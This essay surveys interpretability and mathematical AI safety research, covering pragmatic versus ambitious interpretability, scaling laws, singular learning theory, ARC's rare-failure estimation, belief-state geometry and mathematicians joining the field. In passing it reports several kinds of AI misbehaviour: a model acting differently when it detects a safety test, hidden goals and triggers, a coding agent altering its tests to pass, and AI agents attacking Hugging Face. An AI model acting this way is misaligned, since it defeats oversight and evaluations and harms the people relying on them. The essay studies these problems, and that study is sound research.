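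Even people with similar training disagree about how well neural networks can be understood. In April 2025 Amodei, a physicist, predicted something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Nanda, a mathematician, became more pessimistic. He told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead, because he saw no realistic way to understand a model well enough to give firm guarantees about it. Meanwhile, the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds.

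### Nanda's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that resemble a future safety problem. Nanda argued that researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. He still allowed for curiosity-driven work, but wanted researchers to limit their time on it and then check the results on a proxy task.

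Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt looked like a safety test, which made the test results hard to trust. Researchers found a direction v in the model's internal numbers, h, that corresponded to awareness of being tested. They replaced h with h + αv, where α sets the size and sign of the shift, to suppress this awareness and see how the model behaved without it. They could do this without explaining how the model recognises a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that this simple technique had worked better than more complex ones.

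Nanda made his name by completely reverse engineering a small network, but stopped recommending that approach when it seemed unlikely to deliver what safety required. This is good evidence that the problem mattered more to him than the method. However, DeepMind also has commercial reasons to prefer research that is useful on current models, so his judgement about safety may not be the only reason he changed course.

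### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise his case, researchers should keep trying to explain networks completely because partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure or a deceptive mechanism. Gao accepts that current explanations fail strict tests, so he proposes starting with looser ones and tightening them as methods improve. One test is whether a proposed mechanism can still produce the behaviour after researchers disable the rest of the network. He and others are also training networks in which most weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the mechanisms easier to trace, but it remains unclear whether this approach can lead to a complete explanation of a competitive model.

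A second defence appeals to the history of science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. This is a fair warning against judging all research by its results within a few years. But the same argument would justify almost any interesting project, and its examples leave out the many forgotten scientists whose curiosity led nowhere.

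*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic researchers gradually come to judge work by its practical results instead of its scientific value. Studying a network's interior takes extra effort, and they compare the results with those of methods that skip it. Work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it produces any understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, which is a philosophical reason to keep studying their interiors. Even if that is true, the explanations may be too long for anyone to use.

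Researchers can test part of this dispute directly. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a team gave a model a hidden goal and asked other teams, who did not know the goal, to find it by any method. Such contests compare mechanistic tools with ordinary questioning on a problem that resembles a real safety audit. As with toy models, the answer is known, which is a great advantage. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which current mechanistic tools gave no clear benefit to AI agents that audit other models, and they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". This favours the pragmatists for now, but Gao's argument concerns future models that might behave well in every test people can devise, and current audits provide little evidence about those.

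## What do theories from physics and geometry say about trained networks?

Reverse engineering can reveal which mechanism a network has learned, but it rarely explains why training produced that mechanism rather than another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a physics-like "learning mechanics" could help, and some of the people working on it meet at physics institutes such as the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics. AI safety researchers have taken an interest in four theories from other fields, which concern how models improve with size, which of several solutions training favours, how often a model will fail, and how a network represents things it can't observe directly. Each theory matters for safety only if it could change a decision, such as when to test a model or whether to release it.

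### Power laws for language models

The theoretical physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the study that made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens, the fragments into which a language model divides text. The loss depended heavily on a model's size and very little on its shape. With enough data, it followed

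L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, apart from those that convert tokens into the network's internal numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. To halve the loss, a developer would need about 9,000 times as many weights. Similar laws held for the amount of data and computing power, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

Physicists can calculate which details of a magnet to ignore near its critical temperature, but Kaplan and colleagues had to find by experiment which details of a network have little effect on its loss. When they varied one measure of a network's proportions by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly.

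Training in physics doesn't fully explain the discovery, because a Baidu team led by the computer scientist Joel Hestness had already reported power laws for several kinds of network in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues followed the trends over a much wider range, which required OpenAI's computers, and used them to recommend how to use a given amount of computing power. Part of their advice was to increase a model's size much faster than its training data, but in 2022 DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

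The laws let people estimate how good a model will be before they train it. Developers can use the estimate to decide when to prepare safeguards and test for dangerous abilities. Regulators rely on a similar idea. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold makes sense only if the amount of computation roughly predicts ability.

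However, the loss is an average over all tokens, so rare disasters can barely affect it. Suppose a model's average loss is 3, and doubling its size would reduce this by 0.15. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a disastrous output, and the fault behind these outputs raises the loss on each such token by 10. Fixing the fault would lower the average by only 0.00001, which is 1/15,000 of the gain from doubling. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts text, so a model can achieve a low loss on a swindler's words by predicting them accurately.

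In principle, researchers could fit a curve to the frequency of one dangerous behaviour instead of to the average loss. This works for behaviour that smaller models show often enough to measure, but not for behaviour that first appears in a larger model, because there are no earlier measurements to extrapolate from.

### Why training may prefer some solutions

Two networks can have the same loss and still work differently. One might follow instructions in every situation, and the other only when a prompt resembles a test. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, is about which solution a learner will reach. The algebraic geometer Daniel Murfet and Timaeus, a research group led by Jesse Hoogland, have applied it to alignment.

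Classical statistics usually assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its predictions, but neural networks break this assumption. For example, if a network multiplies one unit's output by zero, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without changing the predictions. The sets of equivalent weights can cross each other or form sharp points, called singularities. Algebraic geometry has tools for studying these shapes.

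Singular learning theory measures how much the weights around a solution can vary without raising the loss much. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines the local learning coefficient, λ, by the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

λ is easy to calculate for a model with a single weight w. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second loss is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of weights keeps it below ε.

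To turn room into a preference, the theory assumes a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability proportional to e^(−n × loss) after n training examples. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum then become negligible. The remaining volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the whole valley receives a weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is the loss at the bottom. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight:

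F = nL + λ log n

Physicists also use the name "free energy" for a quantity that weighs the energy of a state against the number of ways to arrange it. The learner favours the valley with the lowest free energy. The following comparison of the two simple losses uses n = 1,000,000.

| Loss | Width of the region with loss below 1/n | λ | Penalty, λ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.002 | 1/2 | 6.9 |
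| w⁴ | 0.063 | 1/4 | 3.5 |

The penalties differ by 3.45, and e^3.45 is about 32, so the learner assigns the flatter valley about 32 times as much probability. The flatter valley is also about 32 times as wide.

The formula also predicts sudden switches from one solution to another as the number of examples grows. Suppose a simpler solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a more accurate one, but its λ is lower by 10. After 1,000 examples, the accurate solution gains only 1 from its lower loss and has an extra penalty of 69 from its higher λ, so the simpler one wins. After a million examples, the gain is 1,000 and the extra penalty is 138, so the accurate one wins. The switch comes at about 117,000 examples.

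Developers could use such changes to decide when to stop training and inspect a network. They might also change the data so that training favours a different solution. *Patterning* (2026) combines the learning coefficient with measurements of how a network's structure responds to its data. It describes a preference for the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, which is reassuring only if people want the simpler one.

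Until recently, researchers had not compared these measurements with a known mechanism in a pretrained language model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made this comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They studied the simple task of predicting which bracket should close next in a string such as ([]()). They identified a five-stage mechanism for the task by altering parts of the network, then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in its training.

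When the loss became more sensitive to a component's weights, removing that component tended to do more damage. The median correlation between the two changes was 0.51, after adjustment for other factors. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the measure was better at showing that something was changing than where. Two other geometric measures gave more information about individual components, though one did not track the growth of components already in the mechanism.

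Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ, which samples random weights near the trained ones. At this scale, standard settings moved the weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. With settings strict enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the researchers' starting assumptions. This makes earlier estimates harder to interpret, including those by Einar Urdshals and colleagues for models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Exact calculation is not yet an alternative. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier formula can be far from known values even in much simpler models.

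A more basic objection is that developers don't train networks by Bayesian inference. Training follows a single path toward lower loss, which need not end in the region with the lowest free energy. Supporters can reply that λ describes the shape of the loss around a network, however training got there, and that changes in its estimated value have marked stages of learning in small transformers. This justifies using λ to detect change, but not to predict which solution training will reach. The geometry alone also can't identify the computation behind a change, as Ji and colleagues point out, so someone would still have to check whether the change was harmful.

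The choice of singular learning theory is one of the clearer signs of mathematical training in alignment research. Watanabe had published a full account of the theory by 2009, long before anyone applied it to language models, and Murfet already worked in the geometry it requires. But three computer scientists, not mathematicians, tested it against a mechanism they had identified independently.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

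A company can estimate how often its model does something disastrous by running it on a million inputs and counting the disastrous outputs. If the true rate is one in a billion, the company will almost certainly find none, but users may send the model billions of requests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to calculate the rate from the model's weights. Developers could then judge whether the risk was low enough to release the model, or they could train the model to reduce it.

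ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a disaster requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately would take only about three million. But if a single hidden trigger causes all three, the probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Relying on the separate measurements is therefore safe only if there is a way to detect when the conditions are not independent.

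ARC's approach is to assume independence and then correct the estimate whenever there is a reason to. Take two bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that both are 1 is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two vary together. If the bits are independent, it is zero and the answer is 1/4. If they are always identical, it is 1/4 and the answer is 1/2.

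In ordinary arithmetic the reason is sometimes easy to see. A former ARC intern points out in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that a quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so if the two properties were independent, 1/24 would be divisible by both. The true share is 1/12, because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and these two properties are independent, so one sixth of even numbers, or one twelfth of all whole numbers, are divisible by both.

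ARC has proposed two general conjectures. The no-coincidence principle is that if a network does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there must be a reason in its structure. The matching sampling principle is roughly that, given a suitable description of the structure, a "mechanistic" calculation can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling with similar computing power. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its informal rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and its estimated average output under the independence argument is 0. If the output is 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, the estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, not 1, until someone finds a reason for the pattern.

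The clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. The method can also include terms for how three or more units vary together. The paper proves that, for networks of a fixed depth, the method reaches any small enough error n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of units in a layer.

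In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of their method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, the same computing power would have allowed about 5,700 samples. The method's typical error was still below 30% for events expected only once in 100 times that many samples.

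ARC then invited outsiders to do better, in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest allowed any method, although ARC strongly expected the best one to avoid sampling. The first main phase used networks 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, found that purely analytic methods did clearly worse than sampling and carefully chosen sets of test inputs. ARC's method with three-way terms had a 46-fold advantage at four layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32. Calculations from the weights still helped improve sampling. The leading contestants had published nothing, so the survey can't show whether ARC's expectation was wrong.

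AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the second phase, which used networks half as deep and four times as wide. These networks suit ARC's method much better. Even so, the contest is a good test of a theory because ARC fixed the measure of success in advance and paid outsiders to compete on it.

Random networks have no goals, so the results have little direct bearing on alignment yet. Jacob Hilton reported in the talk *Low probability estimation* that ARC's earlier work on rare outputs had also beaten simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler models with random weights, which could be streetlighting, or studying what is easy to study rather than what matters. ARC responds that it will adapt the method to each step of training, recording new structure as it appears. Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, wrote in 2026 that his colleagues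 did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical of the agenda. A language model learns some facts that nobody can derive, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". ARC has to accept these as facts about the data. But if ARC can accept any regularity without an explanation, it might also accept that the model always behaves well, which is what it needs to explain.

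A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything the network computes and to take only facts about its inputs as given, preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers the objection in principle, but no one has tested the distinction on a large trained model. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, called the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

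Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of disaster. ARC's simplest proposal is to have other AI systems judge the model's outputs, but a model more capable than its judges might fool them. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to, and says ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

ARC's working culture shows how researchers' training can affect which problems they choose within an agenda. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a statistical physicist describes a two-week visit in late 2025, at Winer's invitation. The physicist had known about AI safety for years, but had found ARC's earlier ideas hard to turn into experiments and had lost interest in interpretability posts. ARC provided small projects suited to a statistical physicist, who found the work "astonishingly concrete" and spent much of the visit arguing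 about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC looks for recruits in computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics.

Winer says this division of labour is deliberate. One academic might extend the method to transformers, another to abstract computers and another to a problem from condensed matter physics. Their training therefore helps determine who works on which part, while ARC sets the overall aim. The arrangement makes it easy to use specialists, but it may delay work on questions that suit nobody's speciality, such as what counts as a disaster.

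Shared training can also affect which ideas seem convincing. The former intern who wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* spent about three months at ARC and left unconvinced that logic and statistics belonged in one theory. A conversation with Scott Aaronson changed the intern's mind. The intern wondered whether Aaronson's explanation worked because the two shared an academic mathematical language or because the intern already respected him.

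### How networks represent hidden states

Computational mechanics, which physicists began developing in the 1980s, studies how much of the past a predictor needs to remember. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads three quarters of the time and coin B one quarter. After each toss, the person has a 10% chance of secretly swapping coins. An observer who sees only the results can't know which coin is in use, but can track the probability b that it is coin A.

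1. At the start, b = 1/2.
2. After one head, Bayes' rule raises b to 3/4. Allowing for a swap gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.
3. The chance of another head is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6.
4. If another head does appear, b rises to 0.875, or 0.8 after allowing for a swap.

The observer can now forget the individual tosses, because the probability b, called the belief state, contains everything useful for predicting the rest of the sequence. With three hidden states, the belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for different sequences can form a fractal.

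In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and their colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes of this kind and found a copy of the predicted shape in the networks' internal numbers. They knew from the theory in advance what they should find, whereas researchers who use a sparse autoencoder get a list of features to interpret afterwards.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six open language models with up to nine billion weights, without retraining them. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, most of which the team had designed for the study, and tried to recover the belief states with linear probes. The best probe for each combination of model and process explained between 83% and 99% of the variation, while probes for shuffled or random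 belief states explained very little.

A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so Balcells and colleagues also changed the relevant internal numbers. The model predicted about as well as before when they inserted values for the correct belief state, but much worse when they inserted values for an unrelated one.

They also had to rule out the possibility that the probes were only detecting the network's next prediction. In the coin example, the chance of heads is 1/4 + b/2, so a probe can't distinguish the belief state from the next prediction. One of the four families of processes had this property, and there the probes found no extra information, as the theory predicts. In the others, the networks' internal numbers contained more information about the belief state than the next prediction required.

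The team obtained these findings under favourable conditions. They chose processes that the models could already predict well, and they knew every hidden state because they had written the rules. The smallest model sometimes did no better than a predictor that used only the previous letter. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text, and the number of possible states would be enormous.

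The theory also predicts little about how networks behave in unfamiliar situations, which matter most for safety. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how a network will generalise to sequences left out of training. The same study suggests that transformers may represent similar states in similar ways, which would help them generalise, but this hypothesis about the networks goes beyond the theory.

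Riechers probably used this framework because he had worked on computational mechanics as a physicist before turning to AI. His training in physics doesn't explain the idea of a belief state, because researchers in other fields also reached it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, developed the same idea independently. The paper also extends the geometry to interacting agents, which brings it closer to the situations that concern safety researchers.

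Two agents with identical belief states may have opposite goals, but reading those states could still help with a problem that ARC studied in its early years. The visiting physicist illustrates the problem with an AI system that predicts camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may predict normal footage even though its internal state reflects the break-in. An auditor who could read that state might decide not to trust the system's reports. Researchers could first test this in a simulated bank, where they know when a robbery has happened, by checking whether probes built from untampered footage still work after someone tampers with the camera.

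## What have the mathematicians arriving since 2025 come to work on?

In its early years, MIRI had to persuade mathematicians that AI deserved their attention. By the summer of 2026 this was no longer necessary, because AI systems were settling questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Some mathematicians have since turned to AI safety, and two of them are trying to recruit others. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, has co-founded an institute, and Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, has written a survey and opened a public collection of problems.

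### A summer of lost problems

Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* describes the mood at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that July. Days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials scales volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, other polynomials can undo it. ChatGPT had just solved two other major problems. A few months earlier, any one of these results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In September, mathematicians used Anthropic and OpenAI models to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, the first solved in 20 years.

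*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days later, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. They argued that solving famous problems had only been a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies were now pursuing the proxy. A coding agent that alters its tests to make them pass goes wrong in a similar way, so the medallists had encountered a version of the alignment problem in their own profession.

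However, most of the organised response has been about protecting mathematics, so fear for one's work evidently doesn't lead straight to safety research. AGMAI, an independent group of nine members, is advising OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from an internal model. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) urged mathematicians to "own" the technology and use it to do the mathematics they already love. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard in five working groups, none of them on AI safety. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions AI safety in the sixth of its top recommendations, as one aim of partnerships with companies and governments.

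Some mathematicians who move into AI may join AI companies rather than work on safety. The mathematician who started the July 2026 forum thread about recruiting colleagues wrote that most of them were worried about their jobs, and that some leading researchers were joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of extinction. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to count every mathematician who joins an AI company as a recruit to safety.

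### Tsimerman's two moves

Tsimerman's unease about AI predated the summer's results and had been growing for a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. In 2025 he co-wrote "A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence", which classifies the ways that misusing AI or losing control of it could kill all or nearly all of humanity. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News, in *菲尔兹奖得主雅各布·齐默曼转向AI安全领域，将加入OpenAI* (2026), connects this work with Andrew Critch, one of MIRI's early recruits.

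He was also worried about mathematics. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure what future the subject had. His worries about mathematics and extinction are hard to separate, but he had published on extinction a year before AI systems began to solve famous problems.

In July 2026 Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture in number theory. When journalists asked the winners what they would do next, he said he was starting a job at OpenAI. He considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place to work on it was in a machine learning lab, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026).

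He seems to have taken up the post. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported on 8 September that he had taken leave from Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. It also said he would be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which belongs to no company. It is unclear when he started at OpenAI or whether he still works there, so we can't yet tell whether he changed his mind about the best place to work or wanted to work at both.

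MAISI will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area and will hold its first full research semester in January 2027. It has an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and plans to host up to 30 mathematics faculty for a semester. Its published aims are broad. Hemmadi reports that it wants "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks. Tsimerman told Be Giant that he also wants to know how to work out, from the numbers inside a network, what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

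The second aim is the central question of interpretability, which Chris Olah and others without mathematics degrees had pursued for years, so a background in number theory doesn't explain why it was chosen. That background may do more to explain the method, since Cohen reports that Tsimerman hopes to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics. In the Time essay *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way".

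The institute will run like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and will start by teaching visitors the existing theories. When speed matters, it will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman says he has no interest in credit and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. This removes some of the pressure to write for the people who judge work in the visitors' old field, though a Fields medallist can ignore credit more easily than a visitor who must return to a department and apply for grants.

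### Money and posts

ARIA, a UK public funder, is also supporting 15 small projects in mathematics for safe AI, the area that Dalrymple set out, with up to £500,000 each. They include checking hardware and verifying the output of constraint solvers, which are closer to computer science than to pure mathematics.

In a 2026 FAQ for colleagues, one mathematician suggests that mathematicians may soon find it easier to get money for safety work from philanthropists than from the US National Science Foundation. The mathematician also observes that most doctoral students and postdocs are so anxious about their prospects that a colleague could easily interest them in an alignment reading group, if only as a backup. Ben-David and Collins explained the birth of experimental psychology in much the same way. Money and jobs can explain why people would come now, but are less useful for explaining which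 problems they would choose, unless the funders choose for them.

### An invitation arranged by field

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes three attitudes to AI. "Artisanal" mathematicians work by and for humans, "industrial" ones use AI as a collaborator, and "civic" ones ask which of all the theorems they might prove would help humanity most. The survey invites readers to try the civic attitude. It names three properties that mathematicians might define and measure:

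- **Legible:** people can understand how the system represents concepts internally.
- **Steerable:** simple interventions change its behaviour in predictable ways.
- **Cooperative:** its dealings with people and other AI systems turn out well for humanity.

Levine doesn't assume this will be enough, and writes that the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems until there is a sound science of AI.

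The civic question is which problems matter most, but the survey's sections follow the branches of mathematics so that readers can turn straight to their own. Levine closes by urging readers to pick a problem whose language "already feels like home". This makes it easy to start, but a reader's training will then largely determine which question they work on. Critch made a similar appeal in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016) to people "with a taste for theory-building".

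The public collection, Math for AI Safety, contains more than 100 pages of problems grouped into eight research agendas. The survey prints eight individual problems, which call for different kinds of answers.

| Branch | What the problem asks | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | How much longer does a proof become when a reasoner with limited resources uses Löb's theorem? | A bound |
| Probability | How many experiments does it take to recover an agent's model of the world from its choices? | A bound |
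| Algebra | When does a sparse autoencoder find a network's true features, and when does it merge them? | A set of conditions |
| Algebra | How well can a toy network perform if its features may overlap only slightly? | A best possible trade-off |
| Algebra | Which of several available algorithms will a network learn for multiplication in a group? | A probability for each |
| Geometry | Do the solutions that singular learning theory calls simplest always have a readable mechanism? | A proof or a counterexample |
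| Geometry | As training error falls in steps, does some geometric measure of complexity rise in steps? | A definition, then a proof or counterexample |
| Analysis | How likely is a network to learn the wrong goal when two goals fit its training? | A probability |

All eight problems concern toy models or idealised agents, and only the one about steps requires finding a definition. None addresses gradual disempowerment, the danger that Levine's introduction puts first. In that scenario, competition pushes people to hand decisions to systems they don't understand, until companies, states and armies consist mostly of AI agents. The problem about Löb's theorem comes closest, since it concerns agents that make deals with each other. Levine says that what AI ought to do, and who decides, are questions for philosophy, economics and politics.

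### What an answer would look like

The second problem in the table builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent's choices can reveal its beliefs about causes. Suppose treatment A works only on patients with some hidden trait, and treatment B only on those without it. An experimenter gives patients the trait with probability α and watches which treatment the agent prefers. If the agent thinks A cures a fraction p of the patients it suits and B a fraction q, it will switch from B to A when

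αp = (1 − α)q

If the agent switches at α = 0.4, then p/q = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so it is acting as if A were one and a half times as effective. The theorem assumes the experimenter can find the switching point exactly. Levine asks how many trials are needed when each one shows only a single choice. The method also requires knowing what the agent wants, which is usually what is in doubt with a suspect AI system.

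The problem about sparse autoencoders draws on compressed sensing, a theory of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. If only s out of m possible features are active at once, and the network stores them in random directions, then a constant multiple of s log(m/s) dimensions is enough to recover them exactly. With a million features and 50 active, s log(m/s) is roughly 500. But the theorem assumes that every feature's direction is already known, and interpretability researchers are still trying to find those directions. The method did come before the question here, since mathematicians had most of this theory by 2008, long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model.

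The last problem comes from an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right instead of learning to reach the coin. A calculation with a very simple policy shows why such errors are hard to foresee. Suppose the policy sees a constant 1 and the distance d to the coin multiplied by a scale s, with d negative if the coin is on the left. It moves right if

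w₁ + w₂sd > 0

In training, d is always 1 or more, so moving right is always correct. Gradient descent on the standard loss for two-way choices slowly turns the weights (w₁, w₂) towards the direction (1, s), whatever their starting values. After long training, the policy moves right if

1 + s²d > 0

Now someone puts the coin three steps to the left. If s = 2, the left-hand side is 1 − 12 = −11, and the agent goes to the coin. If s = 0.1, it is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and the agent walks away from it. Both policies were perfect in training and differ only in the unit they use for distance.

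Levine asks for the corresponding probability in a two-layer network when a small fraction of training episodes put the coin in a random place. Nobody knows the answer even for a network with two units. With a formula, developers could work out how much variety they need in training to rule out a particular mistake. They would still have to think of the mistake first, and nobody has a list of all the goals that fit a real system's training data.

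### Two hundred pages in a night

AI models did much of the drafting. Levine had Claude Opus 4 read about 100 AI safety papers, summarise them and draft each section in Levine's style. Levine then edited the drafts extensively. In July 2026 Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine asked an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was really open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the first entries in the collection.

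During the check, Sol unexpectedly found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which extends FairBot's cooperation to programs with limited resources. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a proof in the proof checker Lean. Models that can do this can do more than write up other people's mathematics, and some of the problems they propose are probably good.

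Filtering the problems probably matters more than drafting them. Requiring precise statements will remove the vague problems, and some agent foundations researchers think the difficulty lies in those. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal on Manifund, concedes that the theoretical side of the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks solutions. A mathematician who takes a precise problem from the list may also be competing with the models that wrote it, while the work of turning philosophical worries into definitions remains undone. A model that starts from 100 existing papers may tend to extend their agendas, though a human newcomer with the same reading list might do the same.

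This origin makes the collection poor evidence of mathematicians' taste. Levine chose the structure and decided what to print, but a preference for bounds and toy models could come from Levine, the models or the literature the models summarised. Someone could test this by giving a few mathematicians the same papers and asking them to propose problems before showing them the models' list.

Language models also make it easier to apply a familiar method to a new subject. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after another agent gave them the goal. By early October, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) had analysed the incident using a theory of large crowds in which each member responds to the average behaviour of the rest. The author used language models to help program the solver, search the literature and draft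 the text, and published the code so that others could check the numbers. Although the title names the method first, the paper studied a real event that people urgently wanted to understand.

### Beauty, rigour and a six-week programme

Mathematicians were already interested in AI safety before the summer of 2026, so the shock of losing famous problems to AI can't explain all of the interest. From 3 November to 12 December 2025, a programme in Sydney brought mathematicians together with AI safety researchers. The organisers, including Daniel Murfet, wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to do so, and that one of the programme's main aims was to set out guiding questions.

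The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists about 30 sessions. At least eight were on singular learning theory, which is Murfet's area, or methods derived from it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on theories of learning agents, gave seven. There was one session on AI policy, one on the mathematics of evaluations, and one on mechanistic interpretability, given by Olah. The organisers' specialities and contacts explain this mix at least as well as any shared taste among mathematicians.

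The abstracts reveal several motives. Marcus Hutter described his theory of an ideal agent as "elegant". Simon Pepin Lehalleur said it was important to ask what the geometry of singularities can tell us about deep learning, but planned to "largely sidestep" that question and explore the geometry further. Kosoy, by contrast, called unaligned superintelligence the greatest danger facing civilisation and gave that as the reason for mathematical rigour. An abstract is advertising, but it indicates what a speaker expects the audience to want.

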